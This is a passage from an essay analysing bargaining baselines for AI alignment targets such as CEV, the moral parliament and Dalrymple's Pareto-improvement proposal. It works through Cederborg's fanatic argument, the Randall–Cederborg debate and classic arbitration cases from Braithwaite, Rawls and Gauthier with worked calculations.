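The lesser punishment can still be horrific. Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10^15 minds for each heretic, designing them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tormenting them for 10^15 subjective years. The heretics' delegates would accept even this if the AI could devise something far worse, because the difference between what the heretics want and the lesser punishment would look negligible compared with the maximum punishment.

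The usual arguments against giving in to threats don't help here. Treutlein objected that the threat point relies on commitments to unwanted actions, but a fanatic who won the lottery would want to punish the heretics and would need no commitment. The earlier weapon test also has a different result if the person with the new weapon values the harm itself. Using it can then be that person's best option as dictator, which lowers everyone else's baseline.

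In the parliament Bostrom describes, the danger is also imaginary. The option with the most votes always wins, so one fanatic among 100 delegates could never win a real vote. If the other 99 refused to negotiate and voted for what they wanted, they would get it. They make concessions only because the designer has made them believe that a lottery will decide the outcome. Removing that belief would bring back the original problem, and Cederborg notes that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Under proportional chances voting, the fanatic would have a real 1% chance of winning.

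Cederborg doesn't think every way of combining people's preferences has this flaw. To avoid it, he proposes limiting which preferences about a person the AI may take into account.

### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page agreeing with Cederborg. He calls people who sincerely want to reverse what others want "spoilants". They have the most power when it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, for example when the same resources can benefit someone by at most 1 unit but harm them by 100.

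Suppose 1 per cent of the population are hostile. For each of the others, the good outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth −100, and nothing at all is worth 0. Their disagreement payoff is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

An outcome worth nothing to them is therefore a slight improvement on the baseline. The hostile 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources for their own projects in return for harming nobody, and the others would be better off agreeing. Yudkowsky writes that "they can steal the entire future", and he considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a baseline. He adds that people who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, are not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

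We can generalise the calculation. Let s be the hostile share of the population, g the value of the good outcome to everyone else, and −h the value of the worst one. The others' disagreement payoff is (1 − s)g − sh. The most they would give up from the good outcome to avoid the lottery is therefore

g − [(1 − s)g − sh] = s(g + h).

They would give up the whole of g if h is at least (1 − s)/s times g.

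| Hostile share | How many times worse the harm must be than the good outcome is good |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 8 billion | about 8 billion |

The first row resembles a case that a commenter on Cederborg's post suggested, with some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking the others. If being spanked is four times as bad as cake is good, a one-in-five chance of the sadist being in charge cancels out the value of the cake. So the problem can arise without AI or extreme torture. A powerful AI makes it worse because it could raise h enormously, so a much smaller group could have the same effect.

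The calculation assumes that the lottery winner may do anything, whereas Dalrymple would let the winner choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence.

### How much the fanatics get depends on the rule

The amount s(g + h) is the most the others would concede if they had no better offer. Cederborg's argument likewise shows only that they would accept a terrible deal. They may not have to, since a much smaller concession might also satisfy the fanatics. Neither Cederborg nor Yudkowsky applies a particular bargaining rule, so the calculation below is new and uses invented payoffs.

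Suppose 99 ordinary people and one fanatic choose between three outcomes, or a lottery over them.

| Outcome | Each ordinary person | Fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −100 | 0.5 |
| Worst punishment | −M | 1 |

The fanatic's disagreement payoff is 0.01, from a 1 per cent chance of the worst punishment. A 2 per cent chance of the lesser punishment is worth the same to the fanatic, who will therefore accept any higher chance. If M is 10,000, each ordinary person's disagreement payoff is 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, so ordinary people would accept up to a 99 per cent chance of the lesser punishment, with the good outcome otherwise.

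Any deal that sets the chance between 2 and 99 per cent leaves everyone at least as well off as the baseline. The Nash solution gives each of the 100 people an equal share of this range, so the fanatic's share raises the chance by only one hundredth of the range, to about 3 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises fractional gains, which puts the chance in the middle of the range, at about 50 per cent. The next table shows how the results change with M.

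| M | Ordinary person's disagreement payoff | Chance of lesser punishment, Nash | Chance of lesser punishment, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 2% | 6% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | 3% | 51% |
| 100,000 | −999.01 | 12% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | −9,999.01 | 100% | almost 100% |

In the last row, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also includes about a one-in-a-million chance of the worst punishment. Under the egalitarian solution, the chance for M = 10,000 could be almost anywhere between 2 and 99 per cent, depending on the exchange rate between the fanatic's units and everyone else's.

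The Nash solution protects the majority fairly well at first, because the product includes 99 of their gains and only one of the fanatic's. The fanatic gets only about a fraction s of the most that the others would give up, and that maximum is also proportional to s. So the loss due to M grows roughly with s²M, on top of a small loss from matching the fanatic's own chance in the lottery. With one fanatic in a hundred, the lesser punishment becomes certain only when M reaches about 990,000. But if an AI can make M as large as it likes, the Nash solution only raises the level of harm at which the fanatic wins.

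Even the 3 per cent result lowers the ordinary people's expected payoff from 1 to about −2, which is worse than getting nothing. The protection also disappears if the 99 send a single delegate. The Nash solution then multiplies only two gains and selects the middle of the range, about 50 per cent, even though each person's chance in the lottery is unchanged. This is the joint-bargaining paradox again, and here it would leave people worse off for uniting against somebody who wants to hurt them.

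Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's analysis gives the same result for M = 1,000,000. They derive a condition under which the Nash solution picks an option that only an improbable theory favours over one that a highly probable theory favours. This can happen when the disagreement point is far worse for the probable theory than either option. The condition requires the ratio of the two sides' weights to exceed a number that depends on the payoffs. Here the ratio is 1/99, or 0.0101, and the number is 0.0100, so the lesser punishment only just wins. Including the worst punishment in the baseline changes the choice between the other two outcomes, even though nobody chooses the worst punishment itself.

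The anti-utopia point, another of the listed baselines, is more dangerous than the random dictator. It would make each ordinary person's disagreement payoff −M instead of about −M/100. With M = 10,000, the Nash solution would then give the lesser punishment a 99 per cent chance instead of 3 per cent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give the worst punishment a chance of about one third.

In Bostrom's parliament, the result would also depend on how the delegates carried out the deal. If they agreed on a 3 per cent chance of the lesser punishment by having three of the 100 vote for it and 97 for the good outcome, the good outcome would be certain. If they agreed on a 51 per cent chance and 51 voted for the lesser punishment, that punishment would be certain. They could avoid both surprises by all voting for an AI that draws lots, but they don't know that they need to.

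### Whether hostile preferences would survive reflection

One reply is that CEV uses the wishes people would have after learning more and thinking longer, and that few would still want to torture anyone. Arbital gives the example of somebody who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. Hatred based on a factual mistake might disappear in the same way.

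Cederborg's fanatics are harder to dismiss, because they want to punish heretics out of moral belief and not as a means to something else. He points out that the view that heretics deserve eternal torture is common. Nobody knows how many of those who hold it would give it up under ideal conditions. Arbital does not assume that reflection makes everyone kind, and discusses a scenario in which 90 per cent of people, after any reasonable process of reflection, would still approve of creating artificial people and hurting them.

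If reflection changed the minds of 99 out of every 100 fanatics, a hostile share of 1 per cent would fall to 0.01 per cent. By the formula, the others would then give up everything only if the harm were at least 9,999 times as bad as the good outcome is good, instead of 99 times. This is a big improvement if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If there is no limit, reflection would have to change every fanatic's mind.

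The ratio of h to g may well have such a limit. For h to be 99 times g, a person must be indifferent between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the good outcome and a 1 per cent chance of the worst. Many people would probably refuse that gamble if the worst outcome were endless torture. It is less clear that they would refuse if the chance of torture were one in a trillion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention philosophers who respond to similar puzzles about tiny chances of huge payoffs by arguing that utilities must be bounded. If nobody's h could exceed 1,000 times their g, a hostile group of one in a million could take at most about 0.1 per cent of the good outcome's value. But relying on such a bound means trusting a guess about human preferences when a mistake would be very harmful.

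Another option is to exclude the hostile people. Arbital describes a fallback in case most people turn out to be selfish. Those who contributed to the AI project vote yes or no on the plan derived from everybody's wishes. Like the plan, their vote is based on what they would want after reflection. If they reject the plan, the AI repeats the process without the parts of people's reasoning that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors also reject the second plan, the AI shuts down.

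This would probably catch Cederborg's fanatics, since they would torture everyone else if they had unchecked power. But it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which conflicts with the lottery's aim of giving everyone the same influence. Yudkowsky recommends in his note that the baseline be replaced, even though the fallback was already available to him.

### Inside one person's deliberation

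Bostrom designed the lottery for one person's moral uncertainty, and it may be much safer there. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty worry about fanaticism, in which a theory dominates a person's decision because it implies enormous stakes, even though they think it is almost certainly false. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor choosing between a malaria charity and one that claims to save souls from hell. If the donor adds up the theories' ratings on a common scale, even a tiny credence in the religion could decide where the money goes. The Nash solution avoids this because it is scale invariant.

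This protection does not address Cederborg's problem, because his fanatics gain nothing from having intense preferences. In the example above, the fanatic's payoffs run only from 0 to 1. The huge number M appears in the payoffs of the people the fanatic wants to hurt, and it matters because it changes how the worst outcome compares with their other options. If one person had 99 per cent credence in ordinary morality and 1 per cent in a creed on which unbelievers deserve torture, the payoffs could be the same as in the table of 99 people and one fanatic. The answers would also be the same if the credences were used as the powers in the Nash product.

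The problem is smaller for a single donor, because the creed's delegates can't create a hell with a charity budget. If the worst use of the money is about as bad as the best use is good, the creed can extract at most 0.01 × (1 + 1), or 2 per cent of the value of the best use. The donor can also reject the parliament's decision after seeing it, since Bostrom offers the parliament as a rough guide. A person who controlled a very powerful AI would face the original problem again, and the people the creed wants to punish would have no delegates of their own.

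## Using the world without superintelligence as the baseline

Under Dalrymple's proposal, the fanatics in Cederborg's argument couldn't choose to punish the heretics even if they won the lottery, because the punishment would leave the heretics worse off than in a world without superintelligence.

Dalrymple has described the idea in only a few sentences, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, and a reply beneath it. Written out in full, the procedure would be roughly this:

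1. For each person i, work out ni, the utility that person would have without superintelligence.
2. Discard every plan that would give anybody less than their ni.
3. Find out which of the remaining plans each person would choose as dictator, and average the results to get everyone's disagreement payoff.
4. Find the Nash solution from those payoffs, again using only the remaining plans.

Every plan a dictator could choose in step 3 gives each person at least ni, so the disagreement point can't be below the Pareto baseline for anyone. In the lake example, the disagreement point could be below the baseline, because the forecast for the first village was less than it catches today.

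Yudkowsky's figures show how much the filter in step 2 can help. The good outcome was worth 1 to the 99 per cent who aren't hostile. Suppose that life without superintelligence is worth 0.2 to them. A hostile winner can then push them down to 0.2 but no further, so their disagreement payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, compared with −0.01 before. The most they would give up to avoid the lottery falls from s(g + h) to

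s(g − n),

where n is the value to them of a world without superintelligence. The harm h has dropped out of the formula, so it no longer matters how good an AI would be at hurting people. A hostile 1 per cent can extract at most 1 per cent of what the others stand to gain.

But this assumes that the good outcome passes the filter. The filter also protects the fanatics, and a fanatic may think the good outcome is worse than having no AI.

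### The argument that nothing passes

Cederborg made this objection in his reply to Dalrymple, and later developed it with a character called Bob. Bob believes that anyone as powerful as a superintelligent AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic by Bob's standards and doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than he would be without it. If it spares him, Bob is worse off by his own standards. Every plan leaves Bob or Dave worse off, so step 2 discards them all.

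Bob doesn't need anyone else to share his view. If each of 8 billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding it, the chance that nobody held it would be only about 1 in 3,000.

Another version has two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who define heretics differently. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so any plan that improves anybody's life makes the world worse for Gregg or Jeff. Cederborg says the example works only if they are so committed that no amount of extra influence over the future would make them accept such a plan.

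We could leave such people out of the test, but the result would then depend heavily on who remains. Cederborg considers a test that counts only two people, a fanatic who thinks half of humanity are heretics and an altruist who wants people to have good lives on average. Suppose the average person's welfare would be 10 without superintelligence, and an AI could raise it to 100 for anyone it chose to help. A plan that gave non-heretics 100 and heretics −70 would pass, because the average would be 15. If average welfare without superintelligence were 0 instead, a plan could pass while giving heretics almost −100.

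### Whether Bob's values would survive reflection

Cederborg repeated the objection in a later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He argues that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, somebody in a large group will be worse off. The delegates would therefore have no options to vote on, so he concludes that the proposal is not coherent.

Martin Randall was the main defender of the idea in the 2025 discussion under that post, and his side of it appears in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*. He first doubted that Bob's values made sense, asking why Bob would object to an AI that leaves heretics unpunished when they already go unpunished. Cederborg answered that Bob's complaint is about who is in charge, since only the world with the AI has an unethical ruler.

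Randall then gave a 20 per cent chance that objections like Bob's rule out every Pareto improvement, which he thought was high enough to justify more research. He had three reasons for thinking it unlikely, and warned that none of his figures was stable or precise:

- There was a 20 per cent chance that the beliefs would not survive extrapolation of the kind CEV uses.
- There was a 50 per cent chance that some Pareto improvements are compatible with the beliefs. The delegates might create an AI that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to, or many human-level AIs that improve the world without deciding its fate.
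- There was an 80 per cent chance that delegates who knew everything and could reflect for ever would find some "galaxy-brained solution".

If these were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. Randall's overall figure of 20 per cent makes sense if he expected them to fail together, though he may have been rounding.

Cederborg answered each objection. He pointed out that extrapolation would have to change everyone who thinks like Bob. He also expects the view to be stable because it involves no weighing of costs and benefits. Someone who commits a murder remains a murderer whatever good they do afterwards, and Bob classifies the AI in the same way. The attitudes behind Bob's view are also common. Many people would call a witness unethical for not reporting a very serious crime when it was safe to phone, and many care who holds power for reasons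 unrelated to their own interests.

On the second point, Cederborg said that Bob would see creating an AI that can't punish as just another way of not punishing. Creating many weaker AIs would also decide the fate of the world.

His answer to the third point is the most persuasive, because the delegates negotiate only over plans that have already passed the filter. If no plan has passed, they have nothing to negotiate over, however clever they are. A procedure that let them add plans by finding loopholes would also let the fanatics' delegates look for loopholes, which might bring punishment back.

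We know very little about how many people would keep such values after reflection. Randall mentioned survey results in which over 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with such a statement has no consequences for them, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would insist on if the future depended on it. But the argument requires only that a tiny fraction of them be serious.

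### An AI that exists and does nothing

Randall later realised he had missed that the comparison is with a world in which nobody ever builds the AI. Even an AI that does nothing, or bakes a single cake, therefore puts Bob in a world he ranks below the baseline. Randall then called Bob's argument "100% correct" and proposed a different Pareto baseline, in which the AI exists but takes no action.

He reasoned that by the time the AI considers any plans, somebody has already built it. If that was a moral error, no plan can undo it, and Bob can't object to a plan merely because it involves an AI. Bob would also have to consider what would happen next if the AI did nothing, since its makers or another group would probably try again. Another, more technical advantage of the new baseline is that doing nothing always passes the filter, because it is the baseline and so can't leave anyone worse off.

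Cederborg replied with the example of Bob2, who agrees with Bob about morality but doesn't consider something that never acts to be a person. To Bob2, a world with an idle AI has no unethical ruler until the AI acts without punishing Dave. He therefore prefers inaction to every plan that Dave would accept, which leaves inaction as the only option that passes the filter.

Randall found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob. He thought the problem remained under the new baseline but was no longer the biggest one. With septillions of stars in reach, he expected many Pareto improvements to exist unless some people's demands were pathological. Cederborg answered that the number of plans makes no difference if one person insists on something that another refuses.

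The conflict can arise without hatred. In another of Cederborg's examples, builders in ancient Egypt reused the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple in a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed. Intef thinks that anyone with the power to rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Almost nobody else would mind either plan, but if both men consider an AI that makes the wrong choice unfit to rule, no plan satisfies them both. Excluding hostile preferences, a remedy that belongs with rights-based baselines, would therefore not guarantee that some plan passes.

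### How strict the filter has to be

The argument's logic is sound. If everybody has a veto and every preference counts, two people with incompatible demands can block everything. Economists rarely run into this problem because they leave such preferences out without saying so. Cederborg imagines an economist who calls a new policy a Pareto improvement and then hears that it will disappoint people who want heretics to burn. The economist would probably say that satisfying those people isn't the job of economic policy. But an AI that applied the definition of a Pareto improvement literally would have to count their preferences.

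However, Dalrymple's list asks for plans that are "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, which suggests that he would accept a near miss. It is hard to say how closeness should be measured. One rule would be to pick the plan that leaves the fewest people below the baseline. If there is one Bob and he regards a million people as heretics, this rule favors sparing them, because that leaves only Bob below the baseline instead of a million people. But the rule would also require sacrificing one person completely to avoid leaving two others slightly below the baseline, so it gives up the protection for individuals that the filter was meant to provide.

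Another rule would make the largest shortfall as small as possible. This requires a common scale for comparing Bob's outrage with Dave's suffering, and the more intensely Bob feels on that scale, the more the plan will follow his wishes. Cederborg predicts that any rule adjusted until some plan passes will favour people like Bob. His prediction is plausible for this rule, but he doesn't derive it in general, and counting people is a counterexample in the simple case above.

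### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

Most hostile people may be less rigid than Bob and willing to accept compensation. Randall gave an example early in the discussion. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. One button can make up to twenty more cakes, and another can torture people. A heretic's utility is the number of cakes they get minus the torture they suffer. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each cake he gets and each unit of torture a heretic suffers, but loses one for each cake a heretic gets.

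Randall pointed out that giving the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic 1 is a Pareto improvement. Each heretic gains 1 unit, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Randall didn't think this was especially fair, but he thought it was better than the lottery without a filter.

He did not apply a bargaining rule, so the calculations in the rest of this example are new. Take the status quo as the disagreement point and let each heretic get x cakes. The fanatic gets the other 20 − 9x and loses 9x units because of the heretics' cakes, so his gain is 20 − 18x. The Nash product is

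x⁹ × (20 − 18x),

which is largest at x = 1. So the Nash solution is exactly the division that Randall suggested. If the fanatic didn't mind the heretics having cake, everybody would get 2.

No torture takes place under this agreement, because giving a heretic a gain of 1 unit takes one cake without torture and more than one with it. Yet the fanatic's spite raises his share of the cakes from 10 per cent to 55 per cent. The next table shows what happens as the spite gets stronger.

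| Units the fanatic loses per cake a heretic gets | Cakes for each heretic | Cakes for the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 18.2 |

The fanatic gains 2 units of utility in every row. The extra cakes only make up for his annoyance, so spite doesn't make him any better off by his own measure. But the outcome follows his preferences much more closely, since he wants the heretics to have less and they get less. Bob is the extreme case, in which no number of cakes is enough and the heretics get nothing.

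Changing the rule makes little difference. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the fanatic 11 cakes and each heretic 1, and the egalitarian solution gives the fanatic about 10.5 and each heretic 1.05.

Dalrymple's procedure works differently but gives the same result. If the fanatic wins the lottery, he takes all 20 cakes. A heretic who wins can take only 10, because the fanatic needs the other 10 to be no worse off than before. On average, each heretic gains a tenth of 10, or 1 unit, and the fanatic gains a tenth of 20, or 2. The Nash solution can't improve on this for everyone, so the fanatic again ends up with the equivalent of 11 cakes. The filter rules out torture, but it also halves what a heretic can take as dictator while leaving the fanatic free to take everything.

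A large population offers only limited protection against the fanatic. If he loses c units for each cake that anyone else gets, his share of the cakes approaches c/(1 + c) as the number of heretics grows. With c = 1, one fanatic among 8 billion people would get half of everything. With c = 0.01, he would get about 1 per cent. These figures assume that he minds every cake others get and never tires of eating cakes himself. If he couldn't enjoy more than five, the Nash solution would give him five and each heretic half a cake, and the button's other ten and a half cakes would not be made.

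Two spiteful people can block everything even if both accept compensation. Suppose Gregg and Jeff consider each other heretics, and each gains 1 unit from every cake he receives but loses 2 for every cake that goes to a heretic. If a cake goes to someone Gregg considers a heretic, he needs 2 cakes to make up for it. Jeff then needs 4 to make up for Gregg's 2, Gregg needs 8 to make up for Jeff's 4, and so on. No finite number of cakes is enough, so nobody gets any. Cederborg assumed that no compensation would satisfy the two men, but this example only requires each to dislike the other's gains more than he likes his own.

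Randall stated a similar condition informally. He expected Pareto improvements to exist as long as the gains from agreement outweigh the parties' wish to hurt each other, which he thought likely because fanatics and heretics already trade. That is some evidence, but a fanatic who buys bread from a heretic may know that the heretic would otherwise have sold it to somebody else. Refusing to buy would leave the fanatic hungry without doing the heretic much harm, whereas refusing under a Pareto filter would stop the heretic from getting anything.

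### People who are content with the default

Hostility is only one reason somebody might gain little from leaving the baseline. The Nash solution gives a high weight to any party with a small gain, whatever the reason.

Suppose two people divide 10 units of goods that an AI produces, and one of them dislikes living alongside the AI enough to need 4 units in compensation. The Nash solution gives that person 7 units and the other 3. If the AI produced 1,000 units, they would get 502 and 498. Abundance makes a dislike almost irrelevant to the split if a fixed amount of goods can offset it. The cake fanatic's dislike remains relevant because he needs more compensation the more cakes there are for heretics.

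The developers of a software tool based on the moral parliament ran into this when they added Nash bargaining to it. The tool divides a budget between worldviews. One of the developers later said in an online discussion that the results were very sensitive to the default, that real bargains could be rare under plausible defaults, and that anyone happy with the default got disproportionate bargaining power. The team tried or considered several defaults:

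- If each worldview spends its own slice of the budget, there is often a project that suits it perfectly. Everyone then prefers the default to any change, and no compromise is possible.
- A neutral zero, if anyone can define it, does produce compromises. But many of the worldviews would rather have had their own slice to spend.
- If the default is "no future at all", it is hard to strike any bargain with anti-natalists, who believe that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. They may welcome the default.
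- If the default is more of the same, somebody may like that too and oppose any deal that moves far from it.

The developer illustrated the problem with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with what happens nearby. The table shows how much each would gain from two options.

| Default | Gains from option A | Gains from option B | Nash solution picks |
|---|---|---|---|
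| Status quo | 2 and 10 (product 20) | 4 and 6 (product 24) | B |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 (product 120,024) | 10,004 and 8 (product 80,032) | A |

Moving from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain if gains are measured from the status quo, but raises it by only 0.02 per cent if they are measured from the worst possible outcome. The worldview with the most to fear from the default therefore has almost no influence on the choice under the second baseline.

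The team's experience is only an informal report, since they never published an analysis of the defaults, and another person in the discussion expected defaults to matter less. But the pattern follows from the formula for the weights and would also occur with superintelligence. If the default is a world without superintelligence, a healthy person who likes the world as it is has a strong position, while someone with a fatal illness that only a superintelligent AI could cure has a weak one. If the procedure relied on what people said they wanted, everyone would have a reason to sound content.

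### Which world without superintelligence

"No superintelligence" could mean today's world or a forecast of the world if nobody built such an AI. Dalrymple hasn't specified which he means. Elsewhere in his list, he proposes penalising an AI's plans for departing from the status quo, which he defines as the course the world would take if no powerful AI systems took any action. That status quo is a forecast, but the penalty is meant to stop the AI from seeking too much power, and he doesn't connect it to fairness.

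A third possible baseline is the world in which one project stops and others carry on. Randall's baseline comes close to this, because he expects somebody else to try if the AI does nothing. That world might well contain a superintelligence, possibly a dangerous one.

Suppose an AI could give two countries 12 units to divide between them. One country is an established power and the other is a rising one. The payoffs in the table are invented.

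| Baseline | Established and rising power without a deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 6, 4 | 7, 5 |
| Forecast in which nobody builds superintelligence | 4, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Forecast in which a rival project builds an unsafe one | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |

In the second row, the rising power overtakes the established power in the ordinary course of events. Using today's world as the baseline would therefore turn the established power's temporary lead into a permanent entitlement. Suppose a modest plan gives each country 5. The established power could veto it if the baseline is today's world, and the rising power could veto it if the baseline is the forecast without superintelligence, so the plan passes only under the baseline in the last row.

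The baseline in the last row makes agreement easy because it is so bad, but for the same reason its filter protects people very little. If the forecast is that a badly designed AI kills everyone, a plan passes if it leaves each person even slightly better off than dead. Even with this baseline, there may be no plan that everyone accepts. Cederborg supposes that without a deal, a misaligned AI would destroy the Egyptian temple stones along with humanity. Intef and Ahmose could both regard that as an accident and prefer it to an AI deliberately using the stones for the wrong temple.

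A party might also try to change the forecast. A country that speeds up its own reckless AI project makes the last row worse for its rival, much as the second village's bigger boats worsened the first village's forecast. A baseline without superintelligence removes this incentive, because racing to build it can't make the baseline worse. A country could still worsen the baseline with ordinary weapons or trade barriers, unless the baseline is the world as it was on a past date.

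Finally, any forecast of a world without superintelligence is very uncertain. In his proposal to penalize departures from the status quo, Dalrymple wants the AI to treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that it has no incentive to steer people towards one predicted course. If we used the same approach for the Pareto baseline, each person would have a range of payoffs instead of a single ni. Suppose somebody would get between 3 and 7 without superintelligence, and 5 under a plan. The plan passes if it only has to beat the worst forecast but fails if it has to beat the best one. If plans had to beat the best forecast, people whose prospects are very uncertain could veto almost anything, because there is always some forecast in which they do extremely well.

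## Building the baseline from rights or fair shares

Forecasts of what would happen without a deal are uncertain, and even an accurate one may reflect one party's power to hurt another. An arbitrator can instead set the baseline by deciding what each party is entitled to, then measure gains from there, whether or not anyone expects that outcome.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Braithwaite (1955) used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives their payoffs for an evening as follows, with Luke's first.

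| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1/6, 0 | 1/2, 1 |
| Luke plays | 1, 2/9 | 0, 1/9 |

Each man most wants to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. They differ only on the worst outcome, which for Luke is both instruments playing at once and for Matthew is silence.

Braithwaite took the evening when both play as the disagreement point. It is also the threat point in Nash's variable-threat game, and neither man would want to carry out his threat, because each does better by stopping if the other plays on. Suppose Luke plays alone on a fraction p of evenings and Matthew on the rest. Compared with the din, Luke gains (1 + p)/2 and Matthew gains (8 − 7p)/9. Braithwaite wanted equal gains, so he needed an exchange rate. He assumed that each man benefits equally from giving up his safest strategy for the one that best holds the other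 down, while the other plays safe. This makes 5 of Matthew's units worth 6 of Luke's, so

5 × (1 + p)/2 = 6 × (8 − 7p)/9,

which gives p = 17/43. Out of every 43 evenings, Luke gets 17 and Matthew gets 26.

Other rules give Luke fewer evenings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution gives him 1 in 14, and equal gains without Braithwaite's exchange rate give him 7 in 23. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 4 in 11, although the notes print the two men's shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which don't add up to 1. Matthew gets more evenings than Luke under each rule because a breakdown is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew.

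John Rawls objected to this in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Matthew gets more evenings only because he prefers the din to silence, and Rawls did not think that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a principle of justice. He then changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing his violin at the same time. Matthew now loses nothing if talks fail, so on Braithwaite's analysis he may drum as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

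We can see how much the result depends on the baseline by changing it while keeping Braithwaite's rule and exchange rate. He did not make this calculation.

| Baseline | Luke's evenings | Matthew's evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 17 | 26 |
| Neither plays | 26 | 17 |
| Each has half the evenings to himself | 21.5 | 21.5 |

If each man has a right to quiet and needs the other's consent to play, the two men swap shares exactly, even though nothing about them or their tastes has changed.

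The last row fits the complaint in Barry's *Don't Shoot the Trumpeter* (1979) that Braithwaite and others had distributed utility when they should have distributed opportunities. An evening alone in the building is an opportunity, and evenings can be shared out without measuring how much anyone dislikes silence. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry contrasted two conceptions of justice. On the first, terms are just if self-interested people would find them worth accepting given their bargaining power, and on the second, they are just if people could reasonably accept them without relying on that power. Braithwaite's division makes sense on the first conception, and Rawls's objection presupposes something like the second.

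A serious argument for the first conception is that a strong party may have no reason to keep an agreement that doesn't reflect what the party could get by refusing.

### Removing what people gain by force

The economist James Buchanan accepted that argument. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he starts from a world without law, in which people divide their effort between producing things, stealing from others and guarding what they have. These efforts settle into an outcome he calls the natural distribution. Everybody could then gain by disarming, and the first social contract divides what they save. Buchanan admitted that if some people are much stronger, the contract might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than they need to survive.

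The philosopher David Gauthier also wanted to derive morality from bargaining theory, but from a different starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), each person enters the bargain with only what they could have acquired without breaking a rule he calls the Lockean proviso. The proviso forbids bettering your own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's, except where this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off yourself. A person counts as worse off if their situation is worse than it would have been in the other person's absence.

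Suppose a strong party and a weak one would each produce 4 units if they lived apart. If they lived side by side without law, the strong party would take most of what the weak one made, leaving itself with 7 and the weak one with 1. By cooperating, they could produce 12 in total. In this invented example, the three standard rules all divide the gains equally.

| Baseline | Strong party | Weak party |
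|---|---|---|
| Conflict, as in Buchanan (7, 1) | 9 | 3 |
| Conflict, but nobody may get less than 4 | 8 | 4 |
| No gains by force, as in Gauthier (4, 4) | 6 | 6 |

The middle row uses a right as the Pareto baseline but lets power determine the disagreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who combine the Nash solution with a guaranteed minimum in this way. The minimum helps the weak party, but the strong one still gets twice as much.

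An equilibrium baseline would include the proceeds of the robbery, because robbery pays here. Gauthier's baseline excludes them.

The strong party gets 7 by force but only 6 from a bargain that starts from (4, 4), so it seems to have no reason to agree. Gauthier answered with a story about masters and slaves. The masters notice that guards and whips are expensive, so they offer to free the slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. The slaves accept. Once the guards have gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, because only the coercion made those terms attractive. So a deal that includes gains from force will need force to maintain it, and rational people will comply willingly only with a deal that leaves those gains out.

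This is a good argument about deals that depend on everyone's continued goodwill. It is less convincing where the strong party can keep some of its weapons, or where one irreversible decision settles everything. Buchanan could also accept the story, since he expected people to renegotiate once the terms differed too much from what they could get in a fight.

Critics also object that the proviso applies before any agreement exists, so a theory meant to derive morality from self-interest seems to need some morality to get started. They add that the proviso removes the advantage of force but leaves the advantage of talent and luck. If the weak party could produce only 1 unit by itself, even when nobody robs it, the baseline would be (4, 1) and the split 7.5 to 4.5. People who have nothing to offer get no protection, because nobody needs their cooperation.

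Comparing each person's situation with how it would be if the other were absent also fails to settle some simple disputes. If Matthew moved out, Luke could play every evening, and vice versa. Each is worse off because of the other, and no arrangement can give both of them what they would have had alone. Matthew also isn't playing to harm Luke, since he would play just as much if the flat next door were empty.

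### Starting from equal shares

A simpler option is to divide the resources equally, let each party do what it likes with its share, and measure gains from the result. No party can then improve its baseline by arming itself or bargaining hard. In the earlier cake example, the Nash solution gave the party with diminishing returns only a third of the cake when both started from nothing. If both start with half, each keeps half, because any transfer would hurt one of them.

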